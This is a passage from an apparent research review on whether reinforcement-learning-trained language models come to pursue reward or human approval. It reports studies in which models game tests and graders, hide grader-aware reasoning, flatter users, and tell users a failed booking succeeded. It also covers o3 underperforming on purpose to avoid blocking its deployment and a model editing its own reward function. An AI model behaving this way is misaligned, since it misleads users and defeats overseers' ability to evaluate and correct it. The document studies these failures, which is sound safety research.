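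Flaws in the rubric carried over much more completely. The medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B beat the original model on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubrics. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% went to correctness checks or penalties for unwanted content. Switching judges doesn't help much when the new judge applies the same incomplete rubric.

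These figures probably understate how often exploits carry over. Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it, so they miss any exploit that also fools one panel model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's score every 20 steps with that of a stronger judge from another model family, which also misses any trick that works equally well on both judges. Wang and colleagues' results offer only a weak hint about such tricks. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where another language model compares answers, the policy that learned self-praise during instruction-following training scored 10.5, against 8.5 for a policy trained without the bias. Among the policies trained on health questions, the one that learned self-praise scored lower, at 8.5 against 10.6.

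Experiments with code give more evidence of a general tendency. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. After the researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits, Qwen models became better at finding the held-out ones only when the prompt asked them to hack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked the held-out verifiers more often whether or not the prompt asked them to. The Qwen models seem to have gained a skill, while the GPT-OSS models also became more inclined to use it.

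Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference with two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. They used invented documents again, with the grader and another authority disagreeing about a Python style *f*, and compared how often each copy of the model used it:

$$\text{rate}(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}(f \mid \text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

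For one style choice on short Python tasks, training on the unit-test hack raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hack. For gpt-oss-120b, at least, training to cheat one kind of verifier made the model much more responsive to a different, imaginary grader, as the general goal would predict. The effect may have been smaller for Kimi partly because gpt-oss-120b was already following the grader before this training, whereas Kimi barely was.

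### How often models reason about graders

Researchers can also check whether a model's reasoning mentions the grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. This includes reasoning about graders, hidden tests and monitors that might catch misbehaviour, so metagaming is broader than wanting a good verdict.

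Over this stretch of training, metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because on one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. The table gives some of the published rates, along with figures from Højmark and colleagues.

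| Source | Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 on alignment tests, from early to late in this training | Statements that the task was an alignment test | 2% → 20.6% |
| OpenAI | Impossible coding task, late checkpoint → released o3 | Metagaming | 62.1% → 58.3% |
| OpenAI | Task that tempts the model to falsify logs, late checkpoint → released o3 | Metagaming | 54.9% → 2.7% |
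| OpenAI | Sample of real ChatGPT traffic | Assistant turns with confirmed metagaming | about 0.03% |
| Højmark and colleagues | Two o3 checkpoints, on tests designed to expose reward-seeking | Written reasoning about the grader | 30–32% |
| Højmark and colleagues | The same checkpoints and tests | Final actions aimed at the grader | 39–42% |

The rates vary widely because the settings differ. The high ones come from checkpoints without safety training or from scenarios that invite suspicion, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed model thinks about graders during routine work. OpenAI also could not tell whether the rate dropped on the log task because the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or because it had stopped writing such thoughts down.

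Written reasoning misses some cases. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, actions aimed at the grader outnumbered transcripts that mentioned it, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted on the grader without saying so. They also summarize Anthropic's measurements of its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning grew during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

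In one OpenAI transcript, a late checkpoint of o3 plans to "maximize final reward" and adds that "we only care about grade for this conversation". OpenAI notes that the model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. As training went on, the model also came to use words like "scoreboard" and "watchers" to refer to oversight. So it may not have distinguished a verdict from a stored number as clearly as engineers do.

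### Thinking about a grader and wanting its approval

A model may think about a grader for several reasons. A careful programmer asks what hidden tests might check because tests often reveal what the customer needs. A model that wants to help could do the same, and it would mention graders as often as a model that wants to pass.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates some of these cases. In one test, a user claims to be one of the model's graders and makes a request. A judge reads the model's private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. A model that thinks "this person says they grade me, but that changes nothing" therefore counts only as mentioning the grader. Even a model that gives the grader as a reason might want approval only to avoid retraining.

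Cheating on a visible test is also weak evidence that a model's goal is approval. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that the prompt describes. Models can learn task gaming without a flawed reward, for example from documents about reward hacking, and possibly from sound training that made them too persistent. The essay's writer knew of no model confirmed to be a reward-seeker.

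Better evidence comes from cases where the instruction and the grader conflict. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for an odd number, but metadata indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint gives an even number. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which hints about reward gain influence relative to direct instructions during capability training. Still, a model could read a hint in the prompt as part of the task.

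The invented documents reduce that problem, because the model learns about the grader before the test and the prompt doesn't mention it. Quotation marks suit such an experiment, since few models have another reason to use double ones. Across four o3 checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model increased on average relative to that of users, company leaders and an imaginary EU law. The balance between those other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single training run.

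*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes this interpretation, arguing that Claude Opus behaves less like a model trying to satisfy a user, or even to fool a dumb judge, than like one obeying an overpowering urge. A model pursuing a verdict should change course when it learns that its behaviour won't earn one, and the piece reports that getting Opus to do so was nearly impossible. In reply, a defender of the reward-seeking account pointed to the experiment with invented documents, in which behaviour did change with beliefs about the grader. Both could be right, since the experiment tested o3 and open models, not Opus, and any model might act on urges in some tasks and pursue verdicts in others.

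It is also unclear whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to serve some further goal. In the discussion under *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, a co-author described the model's reasoning on ordinary coding tasks as similarly "obsessed" with what the grader wants, but left this question open. One OpenAI result suggests that a further goal sometimes takes priority. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, the released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% for the late checkpoint, and OpenAI thinks concern about the consequences was at least part of the reason. A model whose only goal was to pass the questions in front of it should have answered them correctly. A model with the general goal of getting graders' approval could have failed them on purpose only if it believed that some other grader, outside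 the test, would reward it for failing.

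## The human rater's approval as the goal

Approval is a state of a person's mind, so the appointments function can pass its tests without anyone approving of it. Someone might read the code, try it on their own calendar and be pleased. They may then press a thumbs-up button, which records their approval, though not always accurately. Approval also exists outside training, since a customer can be pleased with a deployed model's work when no program is scoring it.

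*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a production chatbot, gives several examples of ratings that were an imperfect record of users' approval. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Many pressed the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could recognize the type of conversation instead of judging the answer. The developers decided not to train directly on these predictions and used them only as an extra score when ranking sampled answers.

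Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards for the same answer: whether it is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and an easily computed automatic stand-in. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The rater's approval corresponds to the second, but training normally uses only the third.

### Is approval a cheap goal?

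Pleasing people is one of the most common subjects in human writing. Novels, business letters, dating advice and customer complaints all describe what people like and how others try to win them over. A model trained on such writing probably has a well-developed concept of approval before any reinforcement learning. At the invented rate of 50 bits per pointer, the goal of winning the rater's approval might therefore take no more bits to specify than "get a pass". A person's reaction can also appear in the chat itself, as in Cohen's example of a typed compliment.

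Much current training, such as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, involves no person. A model that pursued approval there would have to imagine someone to please, so its target would be similar to Carlsmith's platonic grader. It could imagine a paid rater, the user, the developer or the company. Choosing among these four, if they are equally likely, adds only two bits to the description of the goal. The bigger problem is lost reward, because training corrects the model whenever the imagined person and the actual grader disagree, as the user and the mistaken test do about appointments that touch.

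Human raters also disagree about what to approve. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they should be corrected, in three sets of human preference data. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question. It was 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

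These results weaken the common explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and raters often preferred agreement when the user was right. But the study audited the data without training a model on it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreeing with reward.

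A rater may also favour an answer because it seems kind to the user, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tries to separate these two reasons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because self-agreement then adds to any general taste for supportive replies. They have not tested this. If they are right, a model whose goal was the rater's approval would learn a lot from that person's prompt about what the rater would approve of, and much less when a stranger rated the answers.

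### One signal among many: GPT-4o

An update OpenAI released in April 2025 shows how one form of approval can shift a composite reward. It made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates on several weighted reward signals, for example whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

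Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

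$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.7 + 0.2w$$

The honest answer scores higher until the weight *w* reaches 0.2, after which the flattering one does. Because training compares answers to the same prompt with each other, a small change in *w* near 0.2 can reverse which answer gets strengthened, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher.

Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, though its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

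OpenAI concluded that problems with a model's behaviour should block a launch even when user metrics look good, and promised to add tests for sycophancy. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is still a kind of approval, though a different one, since an answer that pleases someone today may not please them in a month. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

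The episode is good evidence that a component of the reward can change a model's character. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. The explanation also requires only that flattering answers began to score better, not that GPT-4o wanted anyone's approval.

### Models that learned to convince people

Wen and colleagues had already tested whether training could make a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and gave an argument for each answer, while DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot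 study had mostly written a few simple tests, so the researchers gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, who judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
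|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reviewers were no less careful with the trained models' work, and the programmers spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests. When answering questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test a reviewer thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

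These are small models from 2023, and the time limits probably made the reviewers easier to fool. But the programming result is the most informative about goals, because its training reward involved neither a person nor a model of a person. The policy learned to pass simple tests, and reviewers approved its programs because they checked code in a similar way. The two-test reward correlated with the reviewers' judgements at 0.59, while the reviewers' judgements correlated with each other at 0.63. A model can therefore get better at winning approval by training only on test results, without any concept of a reviewer.

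### Training on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on something closer to approval, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down a user might give during a conversation. They simulated the users, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for the model they trained. In each training cycle, they collected conversations with the model, labelled the best and worst by the simulated ratings, and trained on those labels.

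In four experimental settings, users asked a chatbot for support with a problem such as drug use, help booking a trip, advice on whether to try something harmful, or its opinion on a political question. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes, hide the downsides of risky choices and agree with extreme political views. When the booking tool failed and users could not see the error, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

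The researchers then changed the therapy-like setting so that only some of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving well with almost everyone else. It identified this minority from background details, such as signs that a person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The model adjusted to the particular person, which looks more like pursuit of approval than anything Wen and colleagues found. But a set of conditional habits would also produce this behaviour. When two kinds of user reward opposite behaviour, the highest-scoring policy has to treat them differently, and an update can strengthen the habit of encouraging people who sound dependent without strengthening a wish to be liked. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target this way, because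 the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average.

In one attempted fix, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A goal of avoiding a thumbs-down would explain this change slightly better, but training would also produce it without such a goal, because the filter missed the subtler behaviour and users still rated it well.

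The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. Williams and colleagues let a trained model think privately before answering and found that it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, although they had not trained it with private reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports a similar result from training that rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems. In models that had first learned a written set of rules, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reward training. If reasoning can supply an excuse for whatever training rewarded, a kind motive in the transcript is weak evidence of a kind goal, and the absence of "I want them to like me" is weak evidence against a goal of approval.

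### How a small bias grows

More recent work explains much of this without a goal. Shapira and colleagues start from π*, the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. In the notation used earlier, where β is the strength of the penalty, their result implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{agree})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{agree})}{\pi_0(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{correct}]}$$

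If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.1 more than every correcting one, then at β = 0.05 the last ratio is about 7.4 and the best policy agrees 65% of the time. If the reference model agrees 0.1% of the time, the best policy agrees less than 1% of the time. The same reward gap therefore produces much less sycophancy in a model that is confident of the facts.

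The bias in the reward need not match a simple count of raters' preferences. The standard way of fitting a reward model turns the probability that one answer beats another into log-odds. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of ten possible corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The average log-odds are

$$\frac{9 \times 0.41 - 4.60}{10} \approx -0.09$$

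so the reward favours correction on average, even though raters lean towards agreement in nine comparisons out of ten.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

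A similar bias can enter without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the one for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers chose 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause this problem and trained Llama 3.2 3B against a judge using each rubric. They also trained it against rubrics that favoured the opposite qualities. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen qualities gave mixed results.

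Information about the user matters more when the model is answering. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The models also agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, but with only 14% of those who seemed open to it. Models that aimed for approval would show both patterns, but so would models that imitated human text, in which people often tell others what they seem to want to hear.

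### A goal of approval or well-rated habits?

Comparing ratings with the truth, as Wen and colleagues did, can show that something has gone wrong. Redwood Research notes more generally that good oversight that is kept out of training can reveal misbehaviour without revealing the motive. To find the motive, researchers would have to change what the model believes people approve of and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

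The invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used could do this. Copies of one chat model would each learn a different account of how people react to its answers, then respond to a user with a false belief. A model that simply valued honesty would correct the user every time. The other possibilities predict different patterns:

| What the documents describe | Habit of agreeing | Goal of a good verdict | Goal of the user's approval |
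|---|---|---|---|
| Users dislike agreement and mark it down | Agrees | Corrects | Corrects |
| Users like agreement, but a program penalizes it and sets the score | Agrees | Corrects | Agrees |
| Users dislike agreement, but a program rewards it and sets the score | Agrees | Agrees | Corrects |

The researchers would need to compare the copies with each other, not with the original model. When Højmark and colleagues used two sets of documents to teach an early o3 checkpoint about honesty and its grader, both sets made it break fewer promises, probably because both made honesty more prominent. In a test of approval, documents about flattery might similarly make every copy more cautious about flattery.

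None of the sycophancy experiments above included this test, so they don't show whether the models had a goal of approval or just habits that people happened to rate well. The nearest evidence comes from o3's coding tests, where training mainly increased the influence of the grader. This is evidence against the view that this training strengthened a goal of user approval. However, Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments. A coding test would then miss approval-seeking in conversation. It may also matter whose approval the model wants, because a model that wanted a developer's approval, unlike one that wanted a user's, might have a reason to hide problems from the developer.

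## Whether mixed graders teach one goal or many

A policy trained against several graders might develop one goal that covers all of them, such as getting a good verdict from whatever grades it, or it might develop a separate habit for each kind of task. The answer depends partly on how hard reward is to learn as a goal, a question Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano have debated.

### The dispute between Ngo and Christiano

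Ngo was responding to accounts of AI risk by the analyst Ajeya Cotra and by Cohen and colleagues, which he thought relied too much on policies learning to want reward. He expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and remote from anything a policy observes. Training might eventually produce that goal, but he guesses that superhuman AI would arrive first and would already have killed everyone or solved the alignment problem. He points out that people care about pleasure and pain, which they feel, but hardly at all about the connections between their brains' reward centres and the rest of the brain.

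Ngo also doubts that the goal would mean much outside training. Reward depends on the training algorithm, and none is running in an ordinary conversation with a customer. A model that took the goal literally would spend such conversations trying to persuade its developers to add them to the training data. It might not do this if it expected a bad reward, but he notes that the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. In GRPO, for example, adding 10 to every reward in a group leaves every advantage unchanged.

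Christiano replied that training data is all a model ever observes, and that reward looks like one more kind of data, with a central role. Some training methods also include a network that explicitly learns to predict reward, and he saw no reason why it should find reward unnatural to predict. Ngo answered that a policy receives rich input during an episode, but that this input does not include reward. He compared reward to genes, which people find harder to care about than children. Christiano thought this comparison unfair, because a model will understand the idea of reward during training, whereas humans did not understand genes while they were evolving. He preferred to compare wanting children with wanting a legacy after death. People want both, although they do not live to see their legacy.

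Christiano's point about reward prediction is weaker for the language models described earlier. GRPO replaces the trained reward predictor of older methods with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, so most of these pipelines never require the policy to predict its reward. DeepSeek-V4 is a partial exception, because its policy network also learns to judge answers against a rubric.

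Christiano observed that developers often train on a random sample of real conversations. When they do, "reward" has a clear meaning for any conversation in deployment: the score it would get if the developers sampled it. Another participant asked about an AI that copies itself to a distant server just before an explosion destroys its original laboratory and the machine that held the reward. Christiano agreed that reward is ambiguous in that case, but did not think such cases make it ambiguous in ordinary conversations.

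Ngo then imagined an agent that learns, from a credible source, that developers will train on its data only if it misbehaves badly. An agent that maximizes reward on the assumption that its episode will be used for training might misbehave just enough to make that true. Christiano replied that the misbehaviour would earn a low reward, so training would steer the agent away from it. He conceded that the resulting behaviour is hard to summarize in an English sentence. His clearest description was that the agent would learn not to sacrifice reward to get its episode into training.

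This fits Christiano's broader view that it matters little which version of reward a model picks up. If two versions agree throughout training, the model behaves the same way whichever it pursues, and where they disagree, training favours the one that tracks the score more closely. Christiano thinks training then has a good chance of finding a higher-scoring policy that doesn't look very complicated. Ngo listed goals that all sound like "reward" but lead to different behaviour. An agent that wants to impress its critic might rewrite the critic to give top marks and then stop, while one that wants the highest possible *share* of the available reward might shorten its training to a single perfect step.

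Both sides also appealed to human beings, who learn partly by reinforcement and yet care about their children and friends, not only about pleasant feelings. By Bayes' rule, this observation multiplies the odds that reinforcement learning rarely produces reward-seekers by

$$\frac{P(\text{people care about the world}\mid \text{reward-seekers are rare})}{P(\text{people care about the world}\mid \text{reward-seekers are common})}$$

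Christiano used 80% as an example of the ratio's top figure, and another participant put the bottom figure at about 20%, which would multiply the odds by four. But Christiano thinks evolution would have made people care about the world in either case, so he estimates that the ratio is close to one and that the observation changes his odds by less than 10%.

By the end, Ngo's position was closer to Christiano's and Cotra's than it first appeared. Ngo expects policies to care about reward to some extent, and mainly doubts that they will want it for its own sake far beyond the current episode. Christiano and Cotra both put the chance of getting a model that cares about some version of reward at around 50%. Christiano was most persuaded by the objection that optimizing for reward may score little better than a "soup of heuristics", in which case there is no strong reason to expect training to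 favor it.

### When several graders favour a general goal

When a reward has several parts, a policy with a narrow goal, such as passing the tests or pleasing a reader, misses some of the reward, as earlier examples showed. A policy with the general goal of scoring well can avoid this, but only if it can tell what will score well.

Suppose one grader gives 1 to short answers and 0 to long ones, and another does the reverse. Each scores half the episodes. The average score depends on how the training system assigns episodes to graders:

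| Assignment | Always writing short answers | A habit for each kind of task | Aiming for a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding goes to the first grader, chat to the second | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, with no clue to the grader | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random, but something in the episode reveals the grader | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the kind of task predicts which of two graders will be used, a policy that learns a separate habit for each grader earns as much reward as one with the general goal of maximizing reward. If graders are assigned at random and there are no clues to which one applies, the general goal gives no advantage. It earns more only when the grader varies within a kind of task, the policy can find out which grader applies, and the clues vary enough in form that the policy can't just learn a habit for each one.

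Much of the assignment of graders in published pipelines is predictable. The Olmo 3 developers match graders to kinds of task, which the prompt usually makes obvious. DeepSeek-V4's length penalties vary only with its three reasoning modes, so the model could handle them by learning three habits. Its specialist teachers probably need a general goal even less, because each trains on a single domain.

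Agentic tasks come closer to the bottom row. A coding agent can open a test file, and each project has different tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In such settings, learning about the grader helps the agent get more reward, and no fixed habit about answer length or style would replace it.

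These episodes can influence the policy even if they are rare. If they make up 2% of training in the invented example, the general goal raises the average score by only 0.01. But GRPO compares answers to the same task, so when the usual habit is wrong, a single answer that follows the clue gets a large advantage. The update then strengthens whatever produced that answer, which might be the general thought "what will the grader check?" or only the narrower "this file asks for short answers".

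### Does aiming for the score shorten the policy?

Another way to compare one goal with many habits is to ask which gives the shorter policy. Both policies need the same skills, such as writing code and solving equations, so the comparison concerns only what tells the model how to use them. Let *h* be the cost of a habit for one kind of task, *s* the cost of the goal of scoring well, and *k* the cost of whatever the model must still learn about that task's grader. Aiming for the score is shorter when

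$$\sum_i (h_i - k_i) > s$$

The goal saves a lot of training in total when the model can work out what graders reward from its pretraining or from the episode itself, and little when the graders' criteria are arbitrary. For example, learning that Wang and colleagues' biased judge rewards phrases of blessing probably takes about as much training as learning to write them, so the goal saves nothing there.

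A sceptic could argue that the goal of maximizing reward may compress very little. If it amounts to "I should do well on this task", it replaces an instruction that was already short and may add more complexity than it removes. A model could instead aim to do the task as the user intended and learn a few exceptions for cases where graders reward something else. That policy is about as short as score-seeking when grader errors are rare, and longer when there are many errors that a model could predict by thinking about the grader. Accurate graders therefore weaken the case for score-seeking, because they leave fewer exceptions to learn and fewer chances to earn extra reward by thinking about the grader.

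Thinking about the grader also takes tokens, which lowers the reward when there is a length penalty. A model that habitually goes straight to the right answer avoids that loss.

### A race between two ways of scoring well

Meinke's small mathematical model, mentioned earlier, treats the same question as a race between ways of scoring well. It divides a policy's attempts in one environment into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. If *p* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, *r* is their average reward and *l* is the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

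$$E[R] = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's attempts are reward-seeking and earn an average reward of *r*, while the others earn an average of *l*. Training can raise the overall average by making reward-seeking more frequent (if *r* is greater than *l*), by improving the reward-seeking attempts, or by improving the others. At the start *p* is small. If it is 1%, improving the ordinary attempts raises the average 99 times as much as improving the reward-seeking ones by the same amount. The ordinary attempts may therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, which would remove its advantage.

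Adding environments changes how fast reward-seeking develops relative to task-specific skill, because learning in one environment carries over to others. Meinke simply adds up these effects. If a fraction *c* of each improvement carries over to every other environment, then training on *N* similar environments speeds up learning by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*c*. Suppose that 10% of an improvement in reward-seeking carries over, but only 0.1% of an improvement in task-specific skill. With 1,000 environments, reward-seeking develops about 101 times as fast as it would with one, and task-specific skill only about twice as fast.

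Reward-seeking needs more environments to win when it is rarer at the start. Meinke also ran simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and similarity to each other, and found the same pattern. He suggests checking the model by building small language models in which researchers can measure, or even set, the advantage of reward-seeking and how far it carries over.

A reader objected that reward-seeking is not special in carrying over widely, since arithmetic also helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. A more serious limitation is that the model treats reward-seeking as a single tendency and takes the amount that carries over, *c*, as an input. If learning to anticipate a test suite barely helps a policy anticipate a rubric judge, then *c* is small for reward-seeking too, and adding graders of different kinds does not favour a single goal. Experiments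 are needed to measure *c* in real models.

### Experiments on spread

The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether mild forms of cheating lead to severe ones. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that each gave it an opportunity to cheat. In the earliest, it could echo a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. At the end, the researchers gave it a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward, but never trained it to edit that function.

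Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested whether more ordinary kinds of cheating spread from one to another. They trained a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading an "Auditor" network that tried to detect exploitation. They trained the Hacker on one kind of cheating and measured others.

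| Study | What training rewarded | What the researchers measured | Comparison model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flattery, then more serious cheating | Editing its own reward function | 0 of 100,000 trials | 45 of 32,768 trials |
| Beigi and colleagues | Gaming code tests | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Sycophancy | Gaming code tests | 4.2% | 28.3% |

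The Anthropic result is unlikely to be chance. Zero cases in 100,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 32,768 trials would produce roughly one case, far fewer than the observed tampering rate of 0.14% implies. But 0.14% is still low, given that the researchers favoured tampering by telling the model it was in training and giving it a private space for planning. When they trained away the model's flattery, tampering fell substantially but did not disappear, so the two behaviours seem only partly linked.

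Beigi and colleagues found much larger changes, but their comparison model had no reinforcement learning. Some of the extra sycophancy might therefore come from training against a reward model in general rather than from learning to exploit it. They also rewarded the Hacker for evading detection, which ordinary training does not do directly. Training on three kinds of cheating at once, including needlessly long answers, produced more of each than training on any one alone, with sycophancy reaching 68.9% and code gaming 59.7%.

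Neither study shows that the models aimed at a score. Cheating might spread because the model becomes more willing to be dishonest, whether or not a grader would reward it. Some work on reward hacking suggests this. Beigi and colleagues cite Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 study of reward hacking in production training at Anthropic, in which models that learned to hack went on to other misbehaviour, such as appearing compliant only while monitored. Mia Taylor and colleagues report in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) that learning to hack harmless tasks can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. If the new misbehaviour would not earn a better score, a general change in character explains it better than a goal of scoring well.

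Reasoning about graders can also become more common without much successful reward hacking to reinforce it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes OpenAI's researchers, who ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 during the stretch of training in which this reasoning increased. They found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on those tests, and successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare.

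EleutherAI's results also suggest that a variety of exploits is not enough. EleutherAI tried many reinforcement learning setups on its coding problems, varying the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts per problem. Models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. In one example run, hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. This is roughly what Meinke's model would predict for a strategy that is very rare at the start, although EleutherAI studied hacking rather than reasoning about reward.

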